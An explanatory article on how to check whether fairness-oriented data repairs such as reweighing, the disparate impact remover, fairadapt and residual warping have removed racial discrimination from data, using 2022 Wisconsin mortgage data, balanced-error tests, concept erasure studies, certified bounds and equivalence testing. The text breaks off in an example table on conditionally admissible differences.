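# Checking whether a data repair has removed discrimination when no unbiased data exists

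## What a data repair does and what success would mean

Data repair, also called pre-processing, means changing a dataset before training a model on it, so that the model does not learn the discrimination in the data. A repair can change people's features, their recorded outcomes, or how much each person's row counts in training. Repairs are fairly easy to apply, but it is hard to tell whether one worked, because the natural comparison is with the same data without the discrimination, which nobody has ever observed.

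For example, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, used the 2022 Wisconsin data on loan applications that lenders must report under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They kept only Black and non-Hispanic White applicants, which left 83,808 applications, 5.2% of them from Black applicants. Lenders approved 48.6% of the Black applicants and 67.9% of the White applicants, or 66.8% overall. Black applicants were also more likely to have a high debt-to-income ratio (70.2% against 62.9%) and less likely to want the loan to buy a home (34.7% against 39.0%).

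No column in the file shows how much of the 19-point gap in approvals is discrimination. The outcome column records the lender's own decision, which Leininger and colleagues reduced from eight possible results to approved or not approved. It doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid, or whether an unprejudiced lender would have approved the loan. Repayment records wouldn't show how much is discrimination either, since they cover only people who got a loan.

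Race is the protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic on which decisions should not depend, and is written A. The outcome that a model learns to predict is the label, Y, and the other columns are the features, X. Label bias means that the recorded labels differ from the true ones in a way that depends on A. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a US health care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's needs, although the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Selection bias means that A and the outcome together affect who enters the dataset. The paper's example is a Dutch tax fraud register that relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same offence.

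Either label bias or selection bias could produce the Wisconsin gap on its own. Suppose lenders should have approved 67.9% of both groups. Label bias would explain the figures if lenders rejected 28% of the Black applicants they should have approved and made no other mistakes. Selection bias would explain them if every decision was correct, but prospective Black applicants who should have been approved were only 45% as likely to appear in the data as those who should have been rejected, perhaps because loan officers talked them out of applying. The two explanations require different repairs, but the approval rates cannot distinguish between them.

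A trained model satisfies demographic parity when each group receives favourable predictions at the same rate, or the same average score. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the Wisconsin file, a positive case is an approved applicant, so a high AUC means the model ranks applicants much as the lenders did, including any prejudice in the lenders' decisions.

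### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to delete the race column. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, found that this does not always remove the discrimination from a model's predictions, because the model can use other columns that correlate with the deleted one. They call this the redlining effect. The four methods below go further than deletion and differ in which part of the data they change.

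Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders describe in the same paper, changes how much each row counts in training but leaves the features and labels unchanged. It sorts the rows into cells by group a and label y, and gives each cell the weight P(a)P(y)/P(a,y). The numerator is the cell's expected share of the data if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its observed share. For approved Black applicants in Wisconsin, the expected share is 0.052 × 0.668 = 0.0347 and the observed share is 0.052 × 0.486 = 0.0253, so the weight is 1.37, and about 2,100 applicants count as about 2,900. Rejected Black applicants get a weight of 0.65. The weights for White applicants stay close to 1 because they make up nearly the whole file, so their approval rate is already close to the overall rate. In the weighted data, both groups have an approval rate of 66.8%.

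The method takes little compute and is popular. Two software fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Holistic AI, include it. But it gives all approved Black applicants the same weight of 1.37, whether their approvals were obvious or marginal, and it doesn't remove the gap in debt ratios, which a model can still use.

The disparate impact remover changes the features instead of the labels. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, designed it around a rule of thumb from US employment law, under which a selection process is suspect if the minority's success rate is at most 80% of the majority's. (In Wisconsin the ratio is 0.486/0.679, or 72%.) They consider a dataset clean if nobody can predict the protected attribute from the other columns. The remover repairs one feature at a time. It finds a person's percentile within their own group, looks up each group's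 value at that percentile, and gives the person the median of those values. Someone whose loan amount is at the 30th percentile for Black applicants ends up with the same figure as someone at the 30th percentile for White applicants. Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial repair, which moves values only part of the way and so keeps more of the original information.

After a full repair of this kind, each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but the approval rates in the outcome column are still 48.6% and 67.9%. The hope is that a model that uses only the repaired features cannot distinguish the groups and therefore cannot reproduce the gap. Reweighing instead removes the link between race and approval but leaves the link between race and the features.

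The other two repairs change features and labels together, and both need a causal graph, a diagram of which variables the analyst assumes affect which others. In the graph that Leininger and colleagues drew for Wisconsin, race affects the loan amount, the loan's purpose, the debt ratio and the lender's decision. Age and gender also affect other variables, but race does not affect age or gender.

In 2020, Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed fairadapt, which builds what they call a fair twin for each person. The method first sets everyone's protected attribute to a baseline value, such as White, then adapts the variables that race affects, in the order the graph gives. For a Black applicant's debt ratio, it estimates the ratio's quantile among comparable Black applicants and replaces the ratio with the value at the same quantile among comparable White applicants. It adapts the lender's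 decision last, using the features it has already adapted. It estimates these distributions with quantile regression forests, a machine-learning method that predicts a variable's whole distribution, not just its average as ordinary regression does.

Residual-based warping applies the same idea with a simpler method. It ranks a person within their own group, then moves them to the same rank in the reference group. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) describes it in five steps, which are easiest to follow with invented numbers for one Black applicant's loan amount.

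1. Fit two models that predict the loan amount from age and gender, one on Black applicants and one on White applicants. For a person of her age and gender they predict $140,000 and $180,000.
2. Subtract each person's prediction, under their own group's model, from their actual amount. She asked for $160,000, so her residual is $20,000.
3. Rank her residual among those of all Black applicants. Say it is at the 80th percentile.
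4. Find the residual at the 80th percentile among White applicants. Say it is $30,000.
5. Add that to the White model's prediction. Her warped loan amount is $210,000.

White applicants keep their original values. For a yes-or-no variable such as approval, the two models predict probabilities, the steps yield a warped score, and a threshold turns that score back into yes or no. When Leininger and colleagues warped the Wisconsin file, the approval rate of Black applicants rose from 48.6% to 67.9%, exactly the White rate. A bank that trains a model on warped data must also warp each new Black applicant's features before scoring them, so it has to know which applicants are Black.

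Warping changes only what race has affected, never race itself. Bothmann and colleagues count this as an advantage over fairadapt, since philosophers have objected that intervening on a person's race makes no clear sense. But step 3 of warping compares residuals across the entire group, young and old together, which is reasonable only if loan amounts scatter about as widely around the prediction at every age. Both methods also depend on a correct graph. If past discrimination means that Black families apply for mortgages later in life, then race does affect applicants' age, the Wisconsin graph lacks an arrow, and neither method will adjust the age column. In simulations by Bothmann and colleagues, leaving out this kind of arrow made both methods perform worse.

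### The fair world and two assumptions about it

All of this presupposes some idea of a fair world, the unobserved distribution that the data would have had without the discrimination. *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) gives the best-known version, the FiND ("fictitious, normatively desired") world, in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome.

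Bothmann and colleagues derive this definition from Aristotle's principle that fairness treats equals equally and unequals unequally. People differ in many ways, so somebody has to make a normative decision about which differences count for the task. Once a society decides that race must not count, two people who differ only because of race are equals, and decisions about them should be based on the probability each would have had in a world where race made no difference. The word "indirect" is the harder part of the definition. Suppose that race affects a defendant's schooling and neighbourhood, and that these affect the risk of reoffending. Bothmann and colleagues would remove that path too, because they argue that society may take responsibility for such consequences rather than leave the individual to bear them. In the FiND world, a Wisconsin applicant would therefore have a different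 debt ratio as well as a different answer from the lender.

Other researchers remove only the paths they judge unfair and let the protected attribute act through admissible variables, whose influence they consider legitimate. Bothmann and colleagues reply that many current laws do not draw this distinction. That reply is too hasty for the United States at least, where, as Feldman and colleagues point out, disparate impact is not illegal in itself and an employer can defend it by showing business necessity. A lender would surely make a similar argument about debt. Bothmann and colleagues also provide a variant of the FiND world with admissible paths, but Leininger and colleagues use the strict version for Wisconsin and in their repair.

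In the strict version, race has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. Nothing in the graph affects race, so race and the outcome are statistically independent in the fair world, provided that selection into the dataset has not made them dependent. Overall approval rates must then be equal across racial groups. This is the assumption of equal base rates, which states that Y is independent of A in the fair world. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that accepting it means attributing the different rates in the real world entirely to historical discrimination and biases in data collection.

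The alternative is the assumption of equal given features, under which Y is independent of A in the fair world among people with the same X. Two applicants with the same debt ratio, loan amount and purpose then have the same chance of approval whatever their race, but if one group carries more debt, its overall approval rate may be lower. Intermediate assumptions make the outcome independent of A among people who share a chosen subset of the features.

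For Wisconsin, the choice between the two assumptions determines what a repair should do. Under equal base rates, a repair should remove the entire 19-point gap. Under equal given features, some of the gap may stay because Black applicants more often had a high debt ratio, and a repair that closes it completely goes too far. The choice can also affect which columns count as wrong. Favier and colleagues model label bias as a process that flips some labels and leaves everyone's features unchanged, so a repair that rewrites debt ratios would damage sound data. On the FiND view, the debt ratios are themselves a product of discrimination, so a repair that leaves them unchanged is incomplete.

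Equal given features also has a weakness that grows with the number of columns in the dataset. Each added column is another way two applicants can differ, and so another possible justification for a gap, even when the column itself reflects discrimination. The mortgage reports contain over 100 variables, of which Leininger and colleagues used a handful. Equal base rates does not depend on the choice of columns, but it assumes that no part of a gap has an innocent cause.

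Both assumptions are called "We're All Equal" in the literature. Sorelle Friedler and colleagues introduced the phrase for the view that groups are essentially the same underneath biased measurements, and Leininger and colleagues accordingly use it for equal base rates. Favier and colleagues use it for equal base rates among people with the same features. Two papers can therefore both assume "We're All Equal" and disagree about whether a repair succeeded.

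More than one dataset can represent the strict FiND world. Warping Black applicants to the White distribution gives an approval rate of 67.9% for everyone, while warping White applicants to the Black distribution gives 48.6%. Targets in between are also possible. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker regard all of these as equally valid because each removes the effect of the protected attribute. They recommend warping the smaller group because this gives better estimates. Even with a fixed reference group, quite different fair worlds can fit the same biased data.

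### Three questions inside "did it work?"

People who ask whether a repair worked may want to know whether the protected attribute is gone from the data, whether the resulting model is fair, or whether the repair recovered the data each person would have had in a fair world. A repair can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The easiest criterion to check is whether the protected attribute is gone, because this requires only the repaired data. The result depends on which columns are checked. In the Wisconsin data, race is unrelated to approval but clearly related to debt after reweighing, whereas after the disparate impact remover it is unrelated to debt but clearly related to approval. The bigger problem is that passing the check proves little. If every applicant were given the same debt ratio and loan amount, and approval were decided by coin toss, those columns would contain no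 trace of race, but no other useful information either. Removing the attribute is necessary in a FiND world without admissible paths, but far from sufficient.

Whether a model counts as fair depends on the measure and on the data used to test it, and researchers disagree about which data to use. Kamiran and Calders repaired only their training data and always tested on unmodified data, which is what a model receives in use if nobody repairs its inputs. Leininger and colleagues trained and tested on repaired data, and argue that performance is meaningful only on repaired data because the original labels carry the bias that the repair was supposed to remove. Both positions are defensible, but a demographic parity figure from one kind of test data cannot substitute for a figure from the other. If a bank trains a model on repaired data but then gives it applicants' raw features, through carelessness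 or because the bank is not allowed to ask about race, the gap in debt ratios returns and the reassuring figures from the repaired test data no longer describe what the bank is doing.

A fair model is also weak evidence that the data repair worked. A developer can get demographic parity without a repair by adding a fairness constraint, a penalty in training that pushes the model towards equal average scores across groups. A lender could also reach parity by approving the required number of Black applicants at random. Leininger and colleagues use fairness constraints to test repairs. Their test, appFiND, checks whether models predict the repaired labels better under a stronger constraint. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker publish the usual group measures for their own method in an appendix, but warn that such results neither prove nor disprove that it works.

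The remaining goal is to recover the fair world person by person, which is what a rejected applicant would care about. Bringing Black applicants in Wisconsin up to the White approval rate means turning a net total of about 840 rejections, out of roughly 2,240, into approvals. Favier and colleagues stress that balancing the labels is not enough, because the data may end up further from the fair world than it started unless the repair changes the right people's labels. Reweighing does not select whose labels to change. Warping and fairadapt do this by rank, on the assumption that a person's standing within their own group is the same as it would have been without discrimination.

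That assumption holds if discrimination pushed everyone in the group down without changing their order, but fails if it hit some people harder than others. If lenders avoided one Black neighbourhood in Milwaukee but treated other Black applicants decently, the residents of that neighbourhood would rank low among Black applicants because of the discrimination, and a rank-preserving repair would give them the same low rank in the fair world. The repair would correct the group's approval rate but leave the people with the strongest complaint at the bottom of the group. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker accept that nobody can ever identify what discrimination did to one individual, and describe their method as only quasi-individual. In their simulations, where they knew the fair data, warping and fairadapt both brought the average difference in predictions between men and women to almost zero, yet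 the correlation between people's ranks after the repair and their true fair-world ranks was 0.893 for warping and 0.811 for fairadapt.

The difference matters because researchers have begun to use repairs to make claims about individuals. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) subtract a person's predicted chance in the repaired world from their predicted chance in the real one. In their example, a bank turns down a woman named Amina with a score of 0.30, and she objects that she would have scored 0.97 in a world without gender discrimination. Using real mortgage data from 2022, they estimate that being White adds about 0.1 to the privilege score in Wisconsin and 0.22 in Louisiana, other features being equal. Non-White applicants in Louisiana had an average privilege score of −0.25, but the middle 90% ranged from −0.82 to +0.04, so the average is a poor guide to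 any one person's score. The largest part of the Louisiana scores did not come from differences in loan amount, debt or purpose. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that direct discrimination or features missing from the data could explain it, and no repair can rank people correctly on a missing feature.

Amina's figure of 0.97 is right only if the repaired world matches the FiND world for her in particular. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues state this condition formally: a decision about a person is fair if the model's prediction from the repaired features equals that person's own probability in the FiND world. They add that testing this would require that probability, which nobody has.

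## Testing whether the repaired data still reveals the protected attribute

The easiest check on a repair is to compare the groups in the repaired data. If the target is the strict FiND world, any difference that remains in the outcome or in the features that lead to it counts against the repair. (If some differences between the groups are legitimate, a correct repair can leave a gap.)

### One column at a time

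Leininger and colleagues made this comparison for both of their repairs of the Wisconsin mortgage data. The White applicants' unchanged figures are the target.

| Share of applicants | Black, original | Black, fairadapt | Black, warped | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48.6% | 67.7% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Buying a home | 34.7% | 39.8% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| High debt ratio | 70.2% | 66.5% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

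Fairadapt almost closed the approval gap but removed only about half of the gap in high debt ratios, which fell from 7.3 points to 3.6. It also slightly overshot on loan purpose. Warping matched the White group's figures for approval and debt and came within 0.6 points for loan purpose. For the loan amount, a continuous variable, Leininger and colleagues plotted each group's whole distribution. This is better than comparing averages because two groups can have the same average but very different spreads.

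Warping does well here partly because it was built to match the White distribution. A good match shows that the procedure ran as intended, but the match would look just as good if the causal graph were wrong. The comparison covers only the columns that the repairs changed. It should also include age and gender, because a difference in either suggests that the graph is missing an arrow or that selection has distorted the data.

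Repaired data can still reveal the protected attribute when every column has the same distribution in both groups, because columns that reveal nothing separately can reveal it together. Suppose the protected attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X1 is a fair coin flip, and X2 = X1 XOR A, so X2 is 1 when X1 and A differ and 0 when they agree. In both groups, X1 and X2 are each 1 half of the time. Yet anyone who sees both columns can determine A exactly, because A is 0 when the columns agree and 1 when they differ.

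Half of the mortgage applicants in each group might ask for a large loan and half might have a high debt ratio, but in one group the applicants asking for large loans are those with a high debt ratio, and in the other they are those without a high debt ratio. The disparate impact remover repairs one feature at a time, so it would leave this data unchanged. Feldman and colleagues prove that a full repair hides the protected attribute, but their proof treats the data as a single feature.

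Warping can have the same weakness. In Bothmann and colleagues' credit example, it adjusts loan amount and savings separately, each given age and gender. Each woman keeps her rank on both variables, so if loan amount and savings are related differently for women and men, that difference remains after the repair.

### Predicting the protected attribute from all columns

A classifier can use all the columns at once. The checker trains it to predict the protected attribute A from the repaired data, then measures how often its predictions are correct for people who were not in the training data.

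Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of whether the data still reveals race. In Wisconsin, a model that predicts "White" for everyone is right 94.8% of the time. Even in the unrepaired data, only about 8% of rejected applicants are Black, so a model that uses only the approval column and maximises accuracy will also predict "White" for everyone. Because its accuracy is no higher than that of the majority guess, the unrepaired column passes the check.

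Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate (BER) instead, which averages the error rates of the two groups:

The balanced error rate (BER) is the average of two shares, the share of group 0 that the model places in group 1 and the share of group 1 that it places in group 0.

Guessing "White" for everyone now gives a balanced error of 50%, the same as a coin toss. Guessing "White" for approved applicants and "Black" for rejected ones misclassifies 32.1% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants, a balanced error of 40.4%. On the warped data, the same rule has a balanced error of 50%.

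Any yes-or-no decision can be used in this way to guess group membership. Its balanced error is (1 − gap)/2, where the gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates. The lenders' gap of 19.3 points gives a balanced error of 40.4%. Finding the best predictor of race therefore means finding the decision rule whose approval rates differ most between the groups.

Feldman and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the 80% rule. A dataset allows a decision with disparate impact if and only if someone can predict the protected attribute from it with a balanced error of at most

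1/2 − β/8,

where β is the share of the minority that the decision selects. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a decision selects a share β of the minority and a share s of the majority. It has disparate impact if β/s is at most 0.8, so s is at least 1.25β.
2. Guess "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone else. The guess is wrong about a share β of the minority and 1 − s of the majority.
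3. The balanced error is (β + 1 − s)/2. Since s is at least 1.25β, this is at most (1 − 0.25β)/2, or 1/2 − β/8.
4. In the other direction, take a predictor with an error that low and select everyone it places in the majority. The same algebra, run backwards, shows that this decision has disparate impact.

For a required ratio of τ instead of 0.8, the threshold is 1/2 − β(1/τ − 1)/2. With the Wisconsin lenders' β of 0.486, the threshold for the 80% rule is 43.9%. Predicting race from the lenders' own decisions gives a balanced error of 40.4%, which is below the threshold, as expected with a ratio of approval rates of 72%. To certify a repaired version of the data at this approval rate, a checker would need to show that no model can predict race with a balanced error of 43.9% or less.

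The certificate holds only for the approval rate used to calculate it. Suppose the best possible predictor of race has an error of 45%, which passes the Wisconsin threshold. That still permits a gap of 10 points between the groups' approval rates, so a strict lender might approve 10% of Black and 20% of White applicants, a ratio of 50%. As β approaches zero, the threshold approaches 50% and the test can no longer certify anything. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) also shows that, whatever ratio the rule sets, a classifier can violate it with a balanced error arbitrarily close to one half by selecting almost nobody. For a lender that approves few people, both the gap in points and the ratio of rates are worth reporting.

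Feldman and colleagues tested the certificate on three datasets: 118 firefighters' promotion exams, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 census income records. They made 21 versions of each, from unrepaired to fully repaired. Only a few of the versions that passed fell below the 80% ratio, and those were close to the threshold.

That is encouraging, but the same three simple classifiers (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and naive Bayes) were used both to predict the protected attribute and to make the decisions. All three would have an error of 50% on the XOR data. The theorem is about the best possible predictor, but a checker has only the predictors they tried. Feldman and colleagues note that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector.

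### When one classifier fails and another succeeds

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from concept erasure, a form of data repair that tries to remove an attribute such as gender from a representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text or an image. Researchers have often found that after erasure, one classifier could no longer predict the attribute from the representation but another still could.

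Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict race from the first network's representation of each tweet, and trained the first network to make it fail. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They then stopped changing the representation and trained a new classifier on it, using the adversary's architecture and the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training.

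After the removal, a new classifier could still predict the protected attribute with 56% accuracy, compared with 64.5% when no removal was attempted, so the method had removed some of the information but far from all of it. Because the groups were of equal size, 56% accuracy corresponds to a gap of 12 percentage points between them in how often the classifier predicts a given value of the attribute. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the new classifier's accuracy was between 57.3% and 63.1%. The information probably remained because the first network kept changing in ways that defeated one particular adversary before that adversary could adapt.

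Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar failure in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Two debiasing methods greatly reduced gender bias by their own measure, a word's position along the direction from "she" to "he". Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 words that had been most biased before the repair, and tested it on the rest. It recovered the words' original gender association with 88.9% accuracy for one method and 96.5% for the other, down from 98.3% and 98.7% without debiasing. Both methods had left most words near their old neighbours, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

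A repair method can guarantee that its output passes a check. The erasure method LEACE gives the groups identical average representations, so no linear model can predict the attribute better than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear classifier trained to its optimum on those same data must have an AUC of exactly 0.5. This result follows from the construction, so it doesn't show whether the attribute can be predicted on new data or by nonlinear models. The XOR data would pass without any repair, since X1 and X2 average one half in both groups.

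Nonlinear erasure can also leave protected attributes recoverable. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that nonlinear classifiers could partly recover them after earlier nonlinear methods had been applied. In a collection of short biographies, for example, men and women in the same profession remained distinguishable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise describes erasure by nonlinear adversaries as often incomplete. Stronger erasure tends to lose information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the attribute became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation.

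Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, object to defining success by the failure of a chosen adversary, because the definition then depends on the type of model used as the adversary. Their own method still has this problem to some extent, because it removes information relative to a chosen family of functions.

Akbari and colleagues measure dependence without a classifier, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It maps both variables into spaces of nonlinear functions and adds up the squared strengths of all the correlations there. With a suitable choice of functions, called a characteristic kernel, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent, so in principle it would detect the XOR pattern. In a finite sample it works well only if the dependence is fairly smooth, since sufficiently jagged functions would show a correlation even in unrelated data.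 An HSIC value also does not translate directly into a gap in approval rates, so it is hard to say how low it needs to be.

The choice of inputs to the classifier matters as much as the choice of model. He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs, covering 85 pairs of task and sensitive attribute. In all four models, the sensitive attribute remained detectable among photographs with the same task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports the same for most methods on a dataset of biographies. This resembles the XOR example, with the label as one column and the representation as the other. Feldman and colleagues give their classifier only the features, which suits a repair that leaves the outcome unchanged. After a repair that also changes outcomes, the checker should run the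 classifier with and without the outcome column.

*MANCE* (2026) describes a current routine that trains a new nonlinear classifier after the erasure and compares its test accuracy with that of always guessing the larger group. Training a new classifier avoids the failure that Elazar and Goldberg found, but in a file that is 95% White, the comparison needs balanced error instead of accuracy. For the mortgage data, a reasonable version would train several kinds of model from scratch, including boosted trees, and report the lowest balanced error. Six columns can encode race in fewer ways than a representation with hundreds of dimensions can, so failing to recover race from them is stronger evidence that the information is gone, though still not proof.

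### Bounds that cover every model

Some researchers bound how well the best possible predictor of the protected attribute A could perform, instead of searching for that predictor. They use the fact that no model that uses only the repaired data can have a demographic parity gap larger than 1 − 2 × BER*, where BER* is the best predictor's balanced error. If BER* is 45%, no model can have a gap of more than 10 percentage points, even if its developer wants to discriminate. However, BER* is normally unknown.

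*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) restricts the data so that a checker can estimate how well the best possible predictor could guess a person's group. A decision tree sorts people into a fixed number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. In each cell, the best predictor guesses the group that is overrepresented there. Its performance depends only on how many people of each group are in each cell, which the checker can count.

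The counts come from a sample, so FARE puts confidence limits on each group's share of the population, the groups' shares within each cell, and the average across cells, using a separate part of the data for each. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence for every model that takes only the cells as input, whatever the distribution of the data.

In one test on health records, with age as the protected attribute, a model trained on the cells had a gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other models on the same cells, half to maximize accuracy and half to maximize unfairness. All 24 had gaps below 39.1 points. Some of the models trained only for accuracy were less fair than the first model, so testing a single ordinary model would have understated the risk.

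The certificate can be loose. When Jovanović and colleagues reused representations for new prediction tasks, the bound for one task was 73 points, although the measured gap was at most 20. The bound is looser when groups are small. Suppose a checker sets aside 20% of the Wisconsin file and divides those people into 16 equal cells, each with about 1,050 applicants, about 54 of them Black. Even if race were unrelated to the cells, FARE's formulas would give a certificate of somewhat over 50 points, because a population with a much larger difference could easily have produced those counts by chance. Using more cells keeps more information about each applicant but loosens the bound further.

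FARE's certificate also covers only the coarsened data. Fairadapt and warping produce exact loan amounts, so a lender who wanted the guarantee would have to group the repaired data into cells and train only on the cells.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that keeps a more detailed representation than FARE and lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG fits a representation and an adversary on one part of the data, then uses another part to put an upper confidence limit on the gap that the adversary achieves. If this limit exceeds the user's chosen gap, FRG returns no solution. Using separate data corrects a weakness of earlier methods that estimated bounds on their training data, where overfitting can make the bound too low. But the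 guarantee assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, an assumption that FARE avoids by keeping less detail. In practice, Luo and colleagues train a network that they hope is close to the best, and the guarantee can fail if a stronger model exists.

### How large a gap the sample could hide

Many checks end with a significance test, but a high p-value does not by itself show that the repair worked. In their paper on warping, however, Bothmann and colleagues write that p-values should be "consistently high" if the method works, and they take this as strong support for the hypothesis of no difference.

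A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. When the true difference is zero, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even a perfect repair doesn't produce consistently high ones. Small samples produce high p-values for bad repairs too. The 3.6-point debt gap that fairadapt left would typically give a p-value of about 0.03 in a test set containing 20% of the Wisconsin file, but the same gap would give about 0.5 in a tenth of that test set.

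The ranges that Bothmann and colleagues report alongside their tests are more informative, because they show how large a difference might remain. In 95% of their simulation runs, the average difference between men's and women's predicted risk was between −1.5 and 1.2 points after warping, and between −2.7 and 2.9 points after fairadapt.

An equivalence test can show that the gap in a single dataset is small enough to ignore. The checker first states a margin, the largest gap that would not matter, and then tests the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. The repair passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis in both directions. In practice, the checker calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that all of it lies within the margin. With a small sample the interval is wide and the repair fails, so anyone who claims that the gap is gone needs enough data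 to show it.

A 20% test set from Wisconsin contains about 870 Black and 15,900 White applicants. With approval rates near 68%, the standard error of the gap between the two groups is about 1.6 points. The 90% interval therefore extends 2.7 points either side of the estimate, and the more common 95% interval extends 3.2 points. So even a measured gap of zero is consistent with a true gap of up to roughly 3 points. An ordinary significance test would miss a true gap of 2 points more than three times out of four.

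Adding White applicants would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. A checker needs about 2,200 Black applicants, half of the roughly 4,360 in the file, to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 3 points when the true gap is zero. A margin of 1 point requires nearly 20,000.

The test set is easily large enough to check a repair against the 80% rule, which allows a gap of 13.6 points at a White approval rate of 67.9%, but it is too small to show that race no longer affects approval at all. The classifier check has the same limit. With 870 Black applicants, a classifier with a measured balanced error of 50% could still have a true error of about 48.6%, and this result covers only that classifier. The test set should also exclude anyone whose data was used to fit the repair, since a repair can match the groups almost perfectly on its own training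 data.

Random choices in the procedure add further variation. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran audits on US census data. Each audit compared several methods for reducing unfairness, including reweighing, and recommended one. Repeating an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sampled rows, changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. A small improvement after one run of a repair may therefore be noise, and a checker should repeat the whole procedure before giving the result much weight.

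### Missing and wrong records of the protected attribute

Every check so far requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Tomar notes that most institutions running audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or their records are inconsistent. Some groups may be less willing to answer than others, in which case the people whose group is known don't fairly represent the rest.

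In Tomar's experiment, hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than simply rerunning the audit did. This is only mildly reassuring because, although Tomar hid race and sex from the methods, the evaluation used the full records, which a checker with incomplete records can't do.

The law is one reason for the gaps. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, though not on sex or age. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias. Deletion protects the people concerned, but afterwards nobody can rerun the check with a stronger classifier.

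Where records exist but contain errors, the measured gap is usually too small. Suppose the two groups are equally large and a share e of each is recorded as the other, regardless of outcome. The people recorded as Black are then a mixture of 1 − e Black and e White applicants, and the reverse holds for those recorded as White. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

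With an error rate of 10%, a true gap of 19.3 points appears as 15.4.

The effect is much stronger when one group is small. If 2% of each group is misrecorded in a file that is 5.2% Black, more than a quarter of the people recorded as Black are White, because the White group is so much larger. The 19.3-point gap then appears as 14.0 points. At an error rate of 10%, it appears as 6.3 points, because only a third of the people recorded as Black are Black. FARE's certificates can understate the true gap for the same reason. With 2% errors, a bound of 10 points on the gap between the recorded groups allows a gap of nearly 14 points between the true groups.

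A checker who knows the error rate can correct for this by dividing, which widens the confidence interval by the same factor. The correction fails if the errors depend on the other columns. For example, institutions without records sometimes infer race from names or addresses. If they use addresses, the address will predict the inferred race better than the real one. Elazar and Goldberg used race labels that an earlier study had inferred from the words in the tweets and the users' locations, so some of what their classifier recovered may have been dialect rather than race.

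The check is most misleading when it uses the same faulty records of race as the repair. Warping would raise the approval rate of applicants recorded as Black to that of applicants recorded as White, so the check would find no gap. But Black applicants misrecorded as White would have received no adjustment, and those recorded correctly would still rank below White applicants misrecorded as Black. Detecting this requires getting more accurate records for at least a sample of applicants, for example by asking them directly.

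## Testing for dependence after allowing for legitimate differences

If a society regards some of the protected attribute's influence on the data as legitimate, a correct repair leaves that influence in place. The checks so far apply the wrong standard in that case, because they count every remaining link between the attribute and the data against the repair.

A well-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44.3% of the men who applied in 1973 and 34.6% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments that accepted fewer people, and a breakdown by department showed a slight bias in favour of women (Salimi, Rodriguez et al., *Interventional Fairness*, 2019). Anyone who considers the choice of department a fair reason for different outcomes would not want a repair to close the whole gap.

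Department is then an admissible variable, meaning one through which the protected attribute A may influence the outcome because someone has judged the influence legitimate. The test changes from independence to conditional independence. Among people with the same value of the admissible variable D, the outcome Y must not depend on A:

P(Y = 1 | A, D) = P(Y = 1 | D)

If every feature is admissible, this is the assumption of equal given features. If none is, it becomes equal base rates.

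Here is an invented college with 200 applicants, before and after a repair that gives men and women the same admission rate within each department.

| Admitted | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
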